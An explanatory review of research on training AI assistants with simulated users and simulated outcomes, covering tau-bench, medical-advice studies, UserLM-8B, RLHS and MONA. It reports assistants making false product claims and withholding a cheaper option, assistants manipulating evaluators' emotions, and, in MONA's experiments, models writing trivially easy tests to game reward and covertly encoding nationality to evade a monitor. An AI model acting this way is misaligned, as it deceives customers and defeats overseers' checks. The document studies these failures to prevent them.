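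Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to find out who had caused each failure. The agent alone caused 22 of the failures with simulated customers but only 11 of those with people. The customer alone caused 18 of the failures in the simulated conversations and 28 in the human ones. A policy trained with simulated customers would therefore get plenty of practice in avoiding its own mistakes, but less in helping people who leave something out or misunderstand.

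Simulated customers make mistakes, and some go unnoticed because the task still succeeds. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which scores simulated users separately from agents on this family of benchmarks, found that the user had broken its instructions in nearly a quarter of successful runs. A policy rewarded for such a run may have succeeded partly because of the customer's error.

Both teams tried to fix the simulator by changing its prompt. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its politeness and disclosure moved closer to people's, but the share of its turns with dashes rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

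In the smaller study, limiting polite expressions improved calibration by 4.9 points for speakers of African American English but worsened it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator an Indian name and home city improved calibration by 7.9 points for Indian participants, but the same approach worsened it by 8.6 points for Kenyan participants. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because the study had so few tasks and runs, but trainers have little reason to trust a prompt they have not checked against people.

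### Simulated patients and real decisions

Medical advice is a harder test because the user has to understand the answer and decide what to do. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised study with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant received up to two of ten written scenarios and had to choose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind that choice. Doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario and listed the relevant conditions.

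The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. They later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, in 300 simulated conversations:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
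| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a language model did no better than the control group at choosing an action. They were worse at naming conditions; the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high.

In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers examined closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of these participants later added more symptoms. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but participants often left it out of their answer. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which about a third were correct, and participants were not much better than chance at picking the right ones.

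Simulated patients did not predict these failures well. For each model, Bean and colleagues compared the average scores of real and simulated patients across the ten scenarios. For choosing a course of action, the regression coefficients were between 0.20 and 0.33, so when simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only 6 to 10 points higher on average. For naming conditions, the coefficients were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so there was no useful relationship.

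The coefficients for the course of action are low partly because the simulated patients were so uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly. Scores that jump between 0% and 100% produce a shallow slope even if they rank the scenarios correctly. This uniformity is also a problem when the patients' choices are used as reward, because GRPO needs rollouts with mixed results. If simulated patients always understand the advice, a policy earns no extra reward for explaining it better.

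The test used one simulator with one prompt, which told GPT-4o that it had no medical knowledge. That instruction can't remove the medical knowledge in the model. A simulator trained on real patients' conversations might do better. The three assistants date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The participants also read about their symptoms instead of experiencing them. Someone in pain might describe them more fully, or be too worried to think clearly.

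### Paid participants and real customers

In all three comparisons with people, paid participants acted out situations that someone else had written. This role-play can make participants look less capable than real users. A participant may forget that the keyboard exchange depends on the model in stock, while a customer who wants a keyboard is unlikely to forget which kind. Some failures that researchers attribute to users may therefore come from the role-play, and agents might succeed more often with real customers.

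Payment can also make participants more cooperative, because it gives them a reason to finish a tedious conversation. In the larger tau-bench study, GPT-5 screened the conversations and kept only those in which participants had played their role and answered the survey well enough. A researcher checked 51 of its decisions and found that six of the 15 conversations it had rejected were acceptable. If GPT-5 tended to reject terse or careless participants, the study underestimates how much simulators differ from people.

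*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026; not the Chen behind DreamGym) uses real conversations instead of role-play. It draws on 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for partners for their adult children, and 793 of them paid. For 374 of the conversations, a simulator wrote the parent's next message based on the real exchange up to that point. A language model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

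The simulator's messages were too keen by an average of 0.09 points for customers who eventually paid and 0.40 points for those who did not. Among non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages expressed resistance, but only 13.5% of simulated ones did. When one parent wrote "Busy", the simulator instead asked how much the service cost.

Chen also told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. The error fell to 0.10 for non-buyers, but simulated buyers now seemed 0.19 points less keen than the real ones. The difference between the two groups' errors fell only from 0.30 to 0.29, which Chen takes as evidence that prompting can't solve the problem.

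That conclusion is too strong, because even a perfect simulator could show such a difference. Suppose that, after identical conversations, half of all customers resist and never buy, while the other half show interest and buy. A simulator that reproduces this mix exactly will still seem too keen compared with the non-buyers and not keen enough compared with the buyers, because nothing in the conversation so far distinguishes the two groups. The result after the new instruction looks much like this, with an average error close to zero.

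After a sales pitch, 75.2% of the original simulator's messages considered the offer, compared with 45.3% of real customers' messages. This excess enthusiasm is harder to dismiss because buyers made up about half of the sample but only 28% of all customers, which should have made the real messages look keener than usual. The study covers one service, and no human checked the language model's classification of the messages. It also excludes customers who stopped replying, since they left no next message to compare. If the same pattern holds in training, an agent rewarded for keeping customers interested would learn to pitch more often than real customers' reactions justify.

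## Whether assistants trained on simulated users do better with people

A simulated user can differ from people in many ways and still train a good assistant. The direct way to test whether it does is to train several assistants that differ only in their simulated user, then let people try them. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, did this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*.

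The study compared two kinds of simulator. A role-playing simulator is an ordinary assistant model prompted to act as a user, as in CollabLLM. A fine-tuned simulator is a model trained on messages that real people wrote to assistants.

### Four simulated users

Every assistant started as Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that already follows instructions. The simulators all came from the larger Qwen2.5-14B:

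- **Basic role-play.** The simulator writes all the user's messages, with CollabLLM's prompt.
- **Role-play with a real opening.** The first message comes from a real conversation, and the simulator writes the rest.
- **Role-play with personas.** The conversation again opens with a real message, and the prompt adds a randomly chosen manner, such as impatience or careless typing.
- **Fine-tuned.** After a real opening message, the simulator writes the rest. It learned from 268,636 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and OpenAI's models.

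Each simulator received the user's general goal, but the assistant did not. After up to five exchanges, two judge models scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, based on the goal and the whole conversation. GRPO then compared five conversations with the same goal. All training runs used the same judges, judge instructions and algorithm, and each used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

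### What people preferred

For the user study, 283 participants wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement on a topic they picked from a list. At each of at least five turns, two assistants answered side by side. The participant chose the better response, and the conversation continued from there. Counting ties as half a win, the results were:

| Assistant | Compared with | Wins (95% margin) |
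|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic role-play | Starting model | 50.6% (±4.2) |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | Starting model | 58.1% (±3.8) |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | Trained with basic role-play | 57.3% (±3.8) |

Training with the basic role-playing simulator did not measurably benefit people, although it raised the assistant's average score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Training with the fine-tuned simulator helped modestly, but people still preferred the starting model's response about 42% of the time.

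Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal and aware of the context, though some found its responses too long or too literary. Participants liked the thorough drafts from the assistant trained with role-play but complained that it was stiff and relied heavily on bullet points.

An assistant could not get full credit for thinking ahead in this study, because both assistants received the same conversation history. If one asked a useful question, both could use the answer at the next turn. Participants also judged each response before seeing what it would contribute to the finished text, so their choices were a form of foresight feedback.

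### Results on recorded conversations

Suh and colleagues also tested assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 demanding WildChat conversations that they kept out of training. The assistant writes only the last response, and three judge models check it against a list of about 11 requirements written for that conversation. These judges weren't used in training, which reduces the risk of rewarding habits that only the training judges scored highly.

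| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with a real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The fine-tuned simulator beat basic role-play by 7.9 percentage points. Real opening messages account for 3.0 points and personas for 1.1, which leaves 3.8 for the fine-tuning. Of the role-play versions, the user study included only the basic one, so part of the preference it found may come from real opening messages rather than more realistic replies.

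The gains over basic role-play were largest in creative writing (12.9 points), role-playing (11.8) and editing (10.2). There was no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those two areas depends mainly on the assistant's ability to solve the problem, and that conversations with a more realistic user do little to improve that ability.

WildBench favours the fine-tuned simulator somewhat because both draw on WildChat. However, the fine-tuned simulator also came first in the writing study, which did not use WildChat tasks. The order in the table was the same when Suh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant. They trained only one assistant of each size per simulator, so the margins of error do not include variation between training runs.

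Larger fine-tuned simulators produced better assistants. Assistants met 60.7% of requirements when trained with a 7-billion-parameter simulator, 61.5% with 14 billion and 64.8% with 32 billion. For role-play with personas, Suh and colleagues switched to newer Qwen3 models and got 57.5% with 14 billion parameters and 59.2% with 32 billion. Their conclusion that a larger model does not help a role-playing simulator is slightly too strong, since the assistant trained with the larger Qwen3 model beat the one trained with the smaller in 53.3% of comparisons, with a margin of 2.7 points. But the gain in requirements met was only about half as large as the gain from enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters.

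### Training without a simulated user

Another experiment used no simulator. The assistant read the beginning of a real WildChat conversation and wrote the next response, and the same judges scored that response immediately. This assistant met 61.0% of WildBench's requirements and won 49.3% of comparisons (±2.8) with the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator, so the two were about equal. It beat all the assistants trained with role-playing simulators.

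This result makes it harder to credit the simulated follow-up messages for the gains. Exposure to real people's messages may have been enough, at least for WildBench, which tests one response at a time and so suits training on single responses. In whole conversations with five simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 higher than the one trained without a simulator. No participant in the writing study tried the assistant trained without a simulator, so it is unknown whether people would notice the difference.

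### Tests with unfamiliar simulators

Suh and colleagues also paired each assistant with simulators it had not met in training. One was a second fine-tuned simulator, which learned from later WildChat conversations, mostly with newer models. The average scores from the training judges, out of 100, included:

| Simulator in the test | Starting model | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
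|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good when tested with the basic role-playing simulator. They differ only when tested with the fine-tuned simulators, so a developer who tests an assistant with the same role-playing simulator used to train it would miss the problem. Earlier work on training with simulated users usually tested assistants this way.

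Suh and colleagues propose this kind of cross-testing as a cheap substitute for a user study. It ranked the two trained assistants in the same order as people did, but it poorly predicted whether people would benefit at all. The role-play-trained assistant scored 12 points higher than the starting model with both fine-tuned simulators, yet people had no preference between it and the starting model. Both the tasks and the evaluators differed. The role-play-trained assistant, unlike the starting model, had been trained to score highly with these judges, and the participants may not have liked what the judges scored highly.

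### Why a predictable user may be a poor training partner

In reinforcement learning, a transition function gives the probability of each next state after an action. In a conversation, the state is everything written so far, the action is the assistant's response, and the user determines the transition:

```
o_(t+1)  drawn from  P_user( · | o_t, a_t )
```

Here *o*_t is the conversation up to the user's latest message and *a*_t is the assistant's response. Suh and colleagues argue that role-playing simulators make this function nearly deterministic. Suppose real users might react to a draft in five ways, such as asking for a shorter version or changing the subject. Over four follow-up messages, this gives 5⁴ = 625 sequences of reactions. A simulator that always politely asks for one more detail produces only one of them, so the assistant gets no practice with the other 624.

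This account fits well with how Suh and colleagues' assistants performed as conversations got longer. They compared an assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to one trained with real-opening role-play. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, both assistants' scores fell over longer conversations, but the role-play-trained assistant's fell faster. When the role-playing simulator played the user, the gap between the two assistants hardly changed.

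The results with personas are harder to explain with the theory. Personas made the simulated users more varied, but the assistant trained with them won only 51.0% (±2.8) of WildBench comparisons against the one trained without them. Variety probably helps only if it resembles the variety among real users, and a handful of written personas may not provide that.

### Why CollabLLM's users were more satisfied

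CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator, yet its user study found faster work and higher satisfaction. The simulator's prompt is an unlikely explanation because Suh and colleagues reused it. Much else differed:

| | Wu and colleagues (CollabLLM) | Suh and colleagues (basic role-play) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Simulator | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B |
| Training tasks | Document writing, among others | General chat |
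| Reward | Match with a reference, less a length penalty, plus a judge's score | Judges' helpfulness score |
| Human test | One assistant per participant | Two responses side by side at each turn |
| Baselines | Starting model, with and without a prompt to ask questions | Starting model |

The reward may explain much of the difference in results. CollabLLM's length penalty discouraged long conversations, while helpfulness scores may favour the long, polished drafts that some of Suh and colleagues' participants found stiff. CollabLLM's assistant also trained on the kind of task that people later gave it. The starting models matter too, because participants already found Qwen2.5-3B concise and direct, which left less room for training to save them effort.

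The form of the test also matters. CollabLLM's participants kept the same assistant throughout, so an early question could save them time later, whereas in the side-by-side test such a question could not give either assistant an advantage.

The two results may not disagree much. The true win rate of the assistant trained with a role-playing simulator could be as high as 54.9%, and the true rise in satisfaction with CollabLLM could be very small. A decisive test would use CollabLLM's training method to train one assistant with a role-playing simulator and another with a fine-tuned simulator, then repeat its user study with both.

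### Simulators trained on reversed conversations

The fine-tuned simulator in the Berkeley study followed a recipe from Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*. Assistant models normally learn to write the assistant's side of a conversation. Naous and colleagues reversed the roles:

1. They took 343,951 English conversations from WildChat, and GPT-4o summarised the user's goal in each without giving away the details.
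2. The model learned to write the user's first message from this goal.
3. It learned to write every later message from the goal and the conversation so far.
4. After the assistant's last response, it learned to produce a marker that ends the conversation.

The resulting model, UserLM-8B, started from a base model, which had learned to continue text but had not been trained as an assistant. Base models were better starting points than assistants. On conversations from a separate collection called PRISM, UserLM-8B had a perplexity of 7.4, so its predictions of each word fragment were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among about seven equally likely ones. A smaller version trained in the same way had a perplexity of 10.3, and the best of the existing models tested had 20.8.

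Naous and colleagues also ran six tests of behaviour:

| Test | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in first messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Words copied from the stated goal | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending the conversation at the right point (F1 score) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| A detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Staying in the role of user | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
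| Keeping to the goal when offered something else | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |

In the fifth test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it does not know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o had been told to act as the user, but it usually tried to answer its own question because it had been trained as an assistant.

Naous and colleagues then used GPT-4o as the assistant on 65 mathematics and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. They consider the lower score more realistic, but no people attempted these tasks for comparison. UserLM-8B left out more of the optional details, repeated the necessary ones more often, and often added demands that were not in the task, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Real users do these things too, though perhaps less often.

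Naous and colleagues did not train an assistant with UserLM-8B. On a different measure of realism, Zhou and colleagues' User-Sim Index, UserLM-8B scored 62.0, below GPT-4o's 71.2. Suh and colleagues point out that such simulators learn from short goals rather than long instructions, which may explain the lower score.

The same recipe therefore produced one simulator that was useful for training assistants in general chat and another that was unconvincing as a customer. Suh and colleagues' comparison gives another reason to test separately whether a simulator resembles real users and whether it is useful for training. They measured resemblance in nine ways. Similarity in meaning, message length and when conversations ended roughly tracked the quality of the trained assistants, but similarity in average word length and capitalisation did not.

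### Rewarding a simulator for passing as the user

Fine-tuning teaches a simulator to reproduce the message a person actually wrote, although that person could have written many others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, therefore reward a simulator for being hard to distinguish from the real user. (This Wang led neither MTR nor ITPO.)

Their simulator, an 8-billion-parameter model, reads some of a particular person's past messages and a summary of that person's traits. It then writes a reply in a new conversation. A much larger judge model compares this reply with the real one and gives a score *s* from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human one) to 7 (the simulated reply seems to be). The reward is

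```
r = ( min(s, 5) − 1 ) / 6
```

A score of 4, which means a tie, earns 0.5, and any score of 5 or more earns 0.67. Wang and colleagues added this cap because early versions learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones.

They then showed 360 people a user's history with one real and one simulated reply, and asked which was real. The simulator's share of the votes was:

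| Training | Chat | Reddit discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Reward for passing as the user | 57% | 50% |

Wang and colleagues treat the 57% as the best result for chat, but a perfect simulator would score 50%. Fine-tuning alone had already reached that level, and the new reward moved the simulator past it, so the simulator may be exaggerating what people expect a real user to sound like. On Reddit, the new reward did improve on fine-tuning, but so did the reward for similar content. The test covered only single replies to real conversations, so it does not show whether a simulated user stays convincing over several turns. Wang and colleagues also did not train an assistant with the simulator.

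### Using the simulator's own ratings

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* also examines what a simulator contributes to training. Before each message, its simulator privately writes what the user thinks of the latest response, including a rating from 1 to 5. WildChat does not record these thoughts, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them from the real conversations. The simulator then learned to produce them along with the user's messages.

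These ratings agreed moderately with those of real users. On 909 conversations about mathematics and document writing, the rank correlation was between 0.38 and 0.40, depending on the simulator's size. Untrained models of the same sizes, prompted to play the user and give ratings, reached 0.24 to 0.34. The trained simulators' advantage was statistically significant for the two smaller sizes but not for the largest.

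The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with several combinations of simulator and reward, always starting from a real first message:

| Simulator | Source of the reward | WildBench requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 28.8% |
| Role-playing | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Role-playing | Its own ratings | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned on messages only | Separate judge | 40.6% |
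| Fine-tuned with private evaluations | Separate judge | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuned with private evaluations | Its own ratings | 41.4% |

Using the simulator's own ratings worked about as well as using a separate judge and cut training computation by more than half. The saving is the clearest result, because the trained assistants' scores differed by at most 1.6 points, and resampling from the same assistant typically changed its score by up to one point.

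In the table, the simulator fine-tuned on messages beat the role-playing one by only 0.8 points with a separate judge, while Suh and colleagues found a comparable gap of 5.1 points for an assistant of the same size. The gap may be smaller because the assistants in the table learned from ratings of every response, while Suh and colleagues gave one score to the whole conversation. More detailed feedback may make up for some of a role-playing simulator's weaknesses, but no people tried the assistants in the table.

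## Rating a response after its outcome has been simulated

The judges in Suh and colleagues' experiments scored each conversation as soon as it ended, so they never learned whether the assistant's advice had worked. In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), the simulation continues until the user has acted on the advice and seen the result, and the evaluator gives a rating only after that. Liang and colleagues developed the method in response to false answers like the one about the 8K television. They released it in January 2025 and published a later version in July 2026 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

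### From a conversation to a preference

For shopping advice, RLHS works like this:

1. A program makes up three products of one kind, such as televisions. Each has a price and eight attributes, and the description of an attribute can be positive, negative or "not specified". The assistant sees all of this, while the customer sees the prices at most.
2. The assistant talks to a simulated customer who has a requirement, such as 8K resolution.
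3. The customer buys one of the products or nothing, and explains the choice.
4. A world model, meaning a model that predicts how a situation develops after an action, supplies the outcome. The customer might learn that the new television lacks 8K.
5. The customer goes through steps 2 to 4 again at a second shop with the same products.
6. The evaluator reads both conversations and both outcomes, then picks the shop with the more satisfactory service.
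7. The trainers use these preferences to update the policy, either with DPO or with a reward model and PPO.

Without step 4, this is the training on immediate ratings that led to the false 8K claim.

In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-70B simulates the customer, the outcome and the evaluator. The product table already shows whether a television has 8K resolution, so the model has little to invent, and Liang and colleagues describe what the evaluator learns as "ground truth" about the purchase. They also report that a smaller world model simulates outcomes less accurately, so accuracy evidently depends partly on the language model.

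The world model runs only while the trainers collect preferences. During PPO, the reward model scores new conversations without simulating what follows, so it must predict from each conversation whether it would have ended well. If its input includes the product table, it can learn that claims contradicting the table lead to poor ratings. Without the table, it can't tell a false claim of 8K from a true one, and can at best learn to give lower scores to offers that sound too good.

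### Partial and oracle hindsight

Liang and colleagues distinguish two amounts of hindsight. With partial hindsight, the evaluator gets limited information about the outcome, such as whether the purchased product meets the requirement. This is close to what a real customer would find out. With oracle hindsight, the evaluator gets all the information, including details of the products the customer did not buy.

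A customer with partial hindsight may not learn that an assistant hid a better option. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Both options had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. An assistant trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only A was suitable, and the customer bought it. The customer would later find that A does have adjustable racks, but not that B would have cost $180 less. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, though the assistant's statement was also false.

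Partial hindsight could also fail to reveal that an assistant wrongly told a customer that nothing in the shop was suitable. In Liang and colleagues' study with people, participants who bought nothing received no further information. If a training simulation follows the same rule, its outcome gives no way to tell whether the assistant's claim was true.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose a conversation ends at time *T* and the user then acts for *N* further steps. Let *s*_t be the state of the world at time *t*, *a*_t the person's action, and *z*_t the person's internal state, which includes their beliefs. The reward *r* measures how good each step is for the person, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Liang and colleagues define

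```
foresight value at time k = E[ sum of γ^t r(s_t, a_t) for t = k to k + N ],
                            with s_t drawn from P_belief( · | z_t )

hindsight value at time k = E[ sum of γ^t r(s_t, a_t) for t = 0 to k ],
                            with s_(t+1) drawn from T_world( · | s_t, a_t )
```

*P*_belief is the person's own prediction of what will happen, and *T*_world is the transition function of the real world. In ordinary RLHF, feedback is based on the foresight value at time *T*, just after the conversation ends. RLHS instead uses the hindsight value at time *T* + *N*, with a world model simulating the outcome in place of *T*_world.

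With invented numbers, suppose a television with 8K is worth 1.0 to a customer at $1,010 and 0.7 at $1,438, and one without 8K is worth −1.0. The cheap television has a 10% chance of having 8K, but after the assistant's false assurance the customer thinks the chance is 95%. Ignoring the discount, the values are:

| Assistant's response | Purchase | Foresight value | Average hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
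| Truthful | 8K television at $1,438 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Claims that the cheap television has 8K | Cheap television at $1,010 | 0.90 | −0.80 |

The false claim raises *P*_belief from 10% to 95%, so it gets the higher rating on foresight, but it gets the lower one on hindsight because it doesn't change the television. In a summary of the method, Liang and colleagues note that an assistant can also increase its reward by manipulating the evaluator's emotions.

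Hindsight corrects the belief about 8K resolution but may not correct the emotions. The definition assumes that people can accurately judge how good everything has been for them so far. An assistant that convinced a customer nobody can see the difference between 4K and 8K may still get a good rating after the television arrives. The evaluator may also forgive a charming assistant for a bad television, because the evaluator compares the service rather than the purchases.

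### Keeping the assistant's claims out of the outcome

The argument for RLHS depends on the outcome being independent of what the assistant says, once the customer's action is known. In symbols, the simulator has to satisfy

```
P_sim( s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t, conversation )  =  P_sim( s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t )
```

The assistant can still affect the outcome by persuading the customer to buy one television over another, as an adviser should. But describing a television as 8K must not give it 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues' definition ensures this by assuming that the assistant's output does not affect the world's transition function.

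A language model does not satisfy this condition automatically. If its prompt includes the conversation, it predicts the outcome partly from the assistant's claim, which may be its only evidence when the product table lists no resolution. The trainer therefore has to give the world model only the product table, the requirement and the purchase, without the conversation.

In step 3, the customer gives a reason along with the choice, and that reason can also repeat the false claim, as in "I chose option B because it has 8K resolution". The program should therefore forward only the letter B.

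How much influence is too much depends on the alternatives. Suppose that, in a fraction *q* of runs, the simulator treats the assistant's claim about the cheap television as true, and otherwise uses the real 10% chance. The average hindsight value of the false claim is then

```
−0.80 + 1.8 × q
```

If the shop also has a suitable television at $1,438, the truthful response scores 0.70, so the false claim scores higher only if *q* is above 83%. If the shop has no other suitable television, a truthful assistant sells nothing and scores 0, so the false claim scores higher if *q* is above 44%. A leak is therefore most harmful when the truth is disappointing, which is also when an assistant trained on ratings gains the most from a false answer.

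For some tasks, the simulator needs the assistant's output. If an assistant writes a job application, for example, the employer's reaction depends on the text. The simulation then also needs a separate record of the applicant's real qualifications, so that a later background check can expose an invented degree. Similarly, when an agent operates software, the simulator must receive the call that cancels an order, but the message "I have cancelled your order" should not change the order's status.

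A simulated outcome can be independent of the assistant's promises and still be inaccurate. Liang and colleagues claim that their result holds even when the assistant's own world model supplies the outcomes, and they tested a version of this setup. This is plausible as a claim about incentives if the model supplying the outcomes stays fixed while the policy learns, because the assistant then cannot improve an outcome by making promises. But if the model has wrongly learned that a certain brand of television always has 8K, it will make the same mistake when it advises the user and when it simulates the outcome, so the simulated outcome will appear to confirm the bad advice.

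### The error that the theorem bounds

Liang and colleagues support the method with a theorem about how far ahead the simulation has to run. Suppose the reward at each step lies between *r*_min and *r*_max. If the simulation stops after *N* steps, it leaves out steps *N* + 1, *N* + 2 and so on. At each of these, two policies can differ by at most *r*_max − *r*_min, so the error in the difference between their utilities is at most

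```
(r_max − r_min) × ( γ^(N+1) + γ^(N+2) + ... )  =  γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)
```

With γ = 0.9 and a reward range of 1, the bound is 9 at *N* = 0, about 1.09 at *N* = 20 and about 0.046 at *N* = 50.

The theorem expresses this in terms of preferences, assuming the evaluator follows the Bradley-Terry model. If the evaluator sees one outcome as 0.5 points better than another, they have a 62% chance of preferring it. Because the simulation left out part of the future, the correct probability could be anywhere from 36% to 83% at *N* = 20, but only from 61% to 63% at *N* = 50.

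This bounds the error from stopping early and assumes that everything before the stop follows the real transition function. If a world model gave every television 8K resolution, it would be wrong however many steps it simulated, but the bound would be just as small. Longer simulations may even be less accurate overall, because the simulator's errors build up.

For a shopping trip, the bound is also far too pessimistic. One or two steps are enough, because little that could affect the rating happens after the customer buys the television and learns whether it has 8K. For a drug with side effects that appear years later, the bound can be small merely because the formula gives late harm so little weight. At γ = 0.9, harm at step 51 counts for less than half a percent of the same harm today.

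Liang and colleagues treat ordinary RLHF as the case *N* = 0 and present the theorem as support for hindsight over immediate feedback. I don't think it supports that comparison. With *N* = 0, the evaluator would count only the rewards received by the end of the conversation, which are zero for a customer who has not bought anything. A real rater also predicts later rewards, and the theorem does not cover how wrong that prediction can be or how easily the assistant can change it. The case against foresight depends on the argument about beliefs and on the experiments, in which people who used an RLHS-trained assistant made better purchases.

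### An earlier simulator of social consequences

Before RLHS, Pang, Tang and colleagues (2024) had a model act out the consequences of its own draft answers for use in training, in *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation*. (A monopolylogue is a performance in which one actor plays all the parts.) Their simulator, MATRIX, works without human raters or a stronger model.

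Suppose a user asks how to get back at a noisy neighbour and the model drafts a plan to play loud music at night. The model breaks the plan into actions and lists the people and objects involved, which might include the user, the neighbour, a family upstairs and a stereo. It then simulates the user carrying out the plan step by step and the others responding.

The same model also acts as a "social modulator". It rejects impossible actions, determines which characters would notice an event, keeps a record and comments on possible harm. When the characters have nothing more to do, it summarises what happened, then uses the summary to criticise and rewrite its draft. Pang and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers and the simulated scenes. After training, it can answer without running a simulation.

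"Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation" argues that a simulated scene gives more specific criticism than a fixed list of rules, such as the one in Constitutional AI, where a model revises its answers according to written principles. In 875 human ratings, a 13-billion-parameter model trained using simulated scenes aligned with human values better than GPT-4. The raters judged answers to test prompts, which had no real consequences, so this comparison rests on foresight feedback.

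MATRIX does not satisfy the independence condition, since the simulator reads the answer and the same model produces both the answer and the simulation. This probably does less harm than it would in RLHS, because the simulation produces a criticism rather than a score, and the model learns to imitate the revised answer instead of searching thousands of answers for the one that simulated people like best. But a harm that the model fails to predict when drafting may also be missing from its simulation. Pang and colleagues accept that the simulation creates no new knowledge, and say it activates knowledge of social norms already in the model.

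### The case for approving plans in advance

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite view to Liang and colleagues. They argue that an overseer should reward an action for how useful it seems in advance and ignore its actual outcome.

They are concerned with reward hacking that takes several steps, which they define as a strategy that earns a high reward in an undesired way and needs at least two steps that would not be enough on their own. A long strategy can be hard for people to understand, but ordinary reinforcement learning will still strengthen it if it produces good measured results. An overseer who does not understand the strategy cannot tell whether it is brilliant or has taken the system into a situation where the reward no longer measures what people want.

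Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), changes what each action gets credit for:

```
ordinary RL:  maximise  r(s_i, a_i) + E[ γ r(s_(i+1), a_(i+1)) + γ² r(s_(i+2), a_(i+2)) + ... ]
MONA:         maximise  r_immediate(s_i, a_i) + r_approval(s_i, a_i)
```

The approval term is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. A MONA-trained policy can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer at the time.

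In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a Gemini 1.5 Flash model write tests for a programming task and then write code to pass them. They rewarded the model for writing correct tests, whether or not the tests covered the task well, and then for the number of its own tests that its code passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and code that did little more than pass them. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests.

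With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on the separate tests. Both versions used the same rewards for each step and differed only in that MONA gave the first step no credit for success in the second. Training therefore didn't reward the model for making its own tests easy.

In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The data was rigged so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode the nationality in the rewritten text without triggering a monitor that checked for it. Under MONA, it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

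These environments were built to make the problem visible, and the language-model tasks had only two steps. The results show that the failure can happen and that MONA can prevent it, but not how often the failure would occur in ordinary training.

### Where simulated outcomes fall on MONA's scale

Farquhar and colleagues rank possible sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task.
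2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the AI finishes the task.
3. A more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the estimate.
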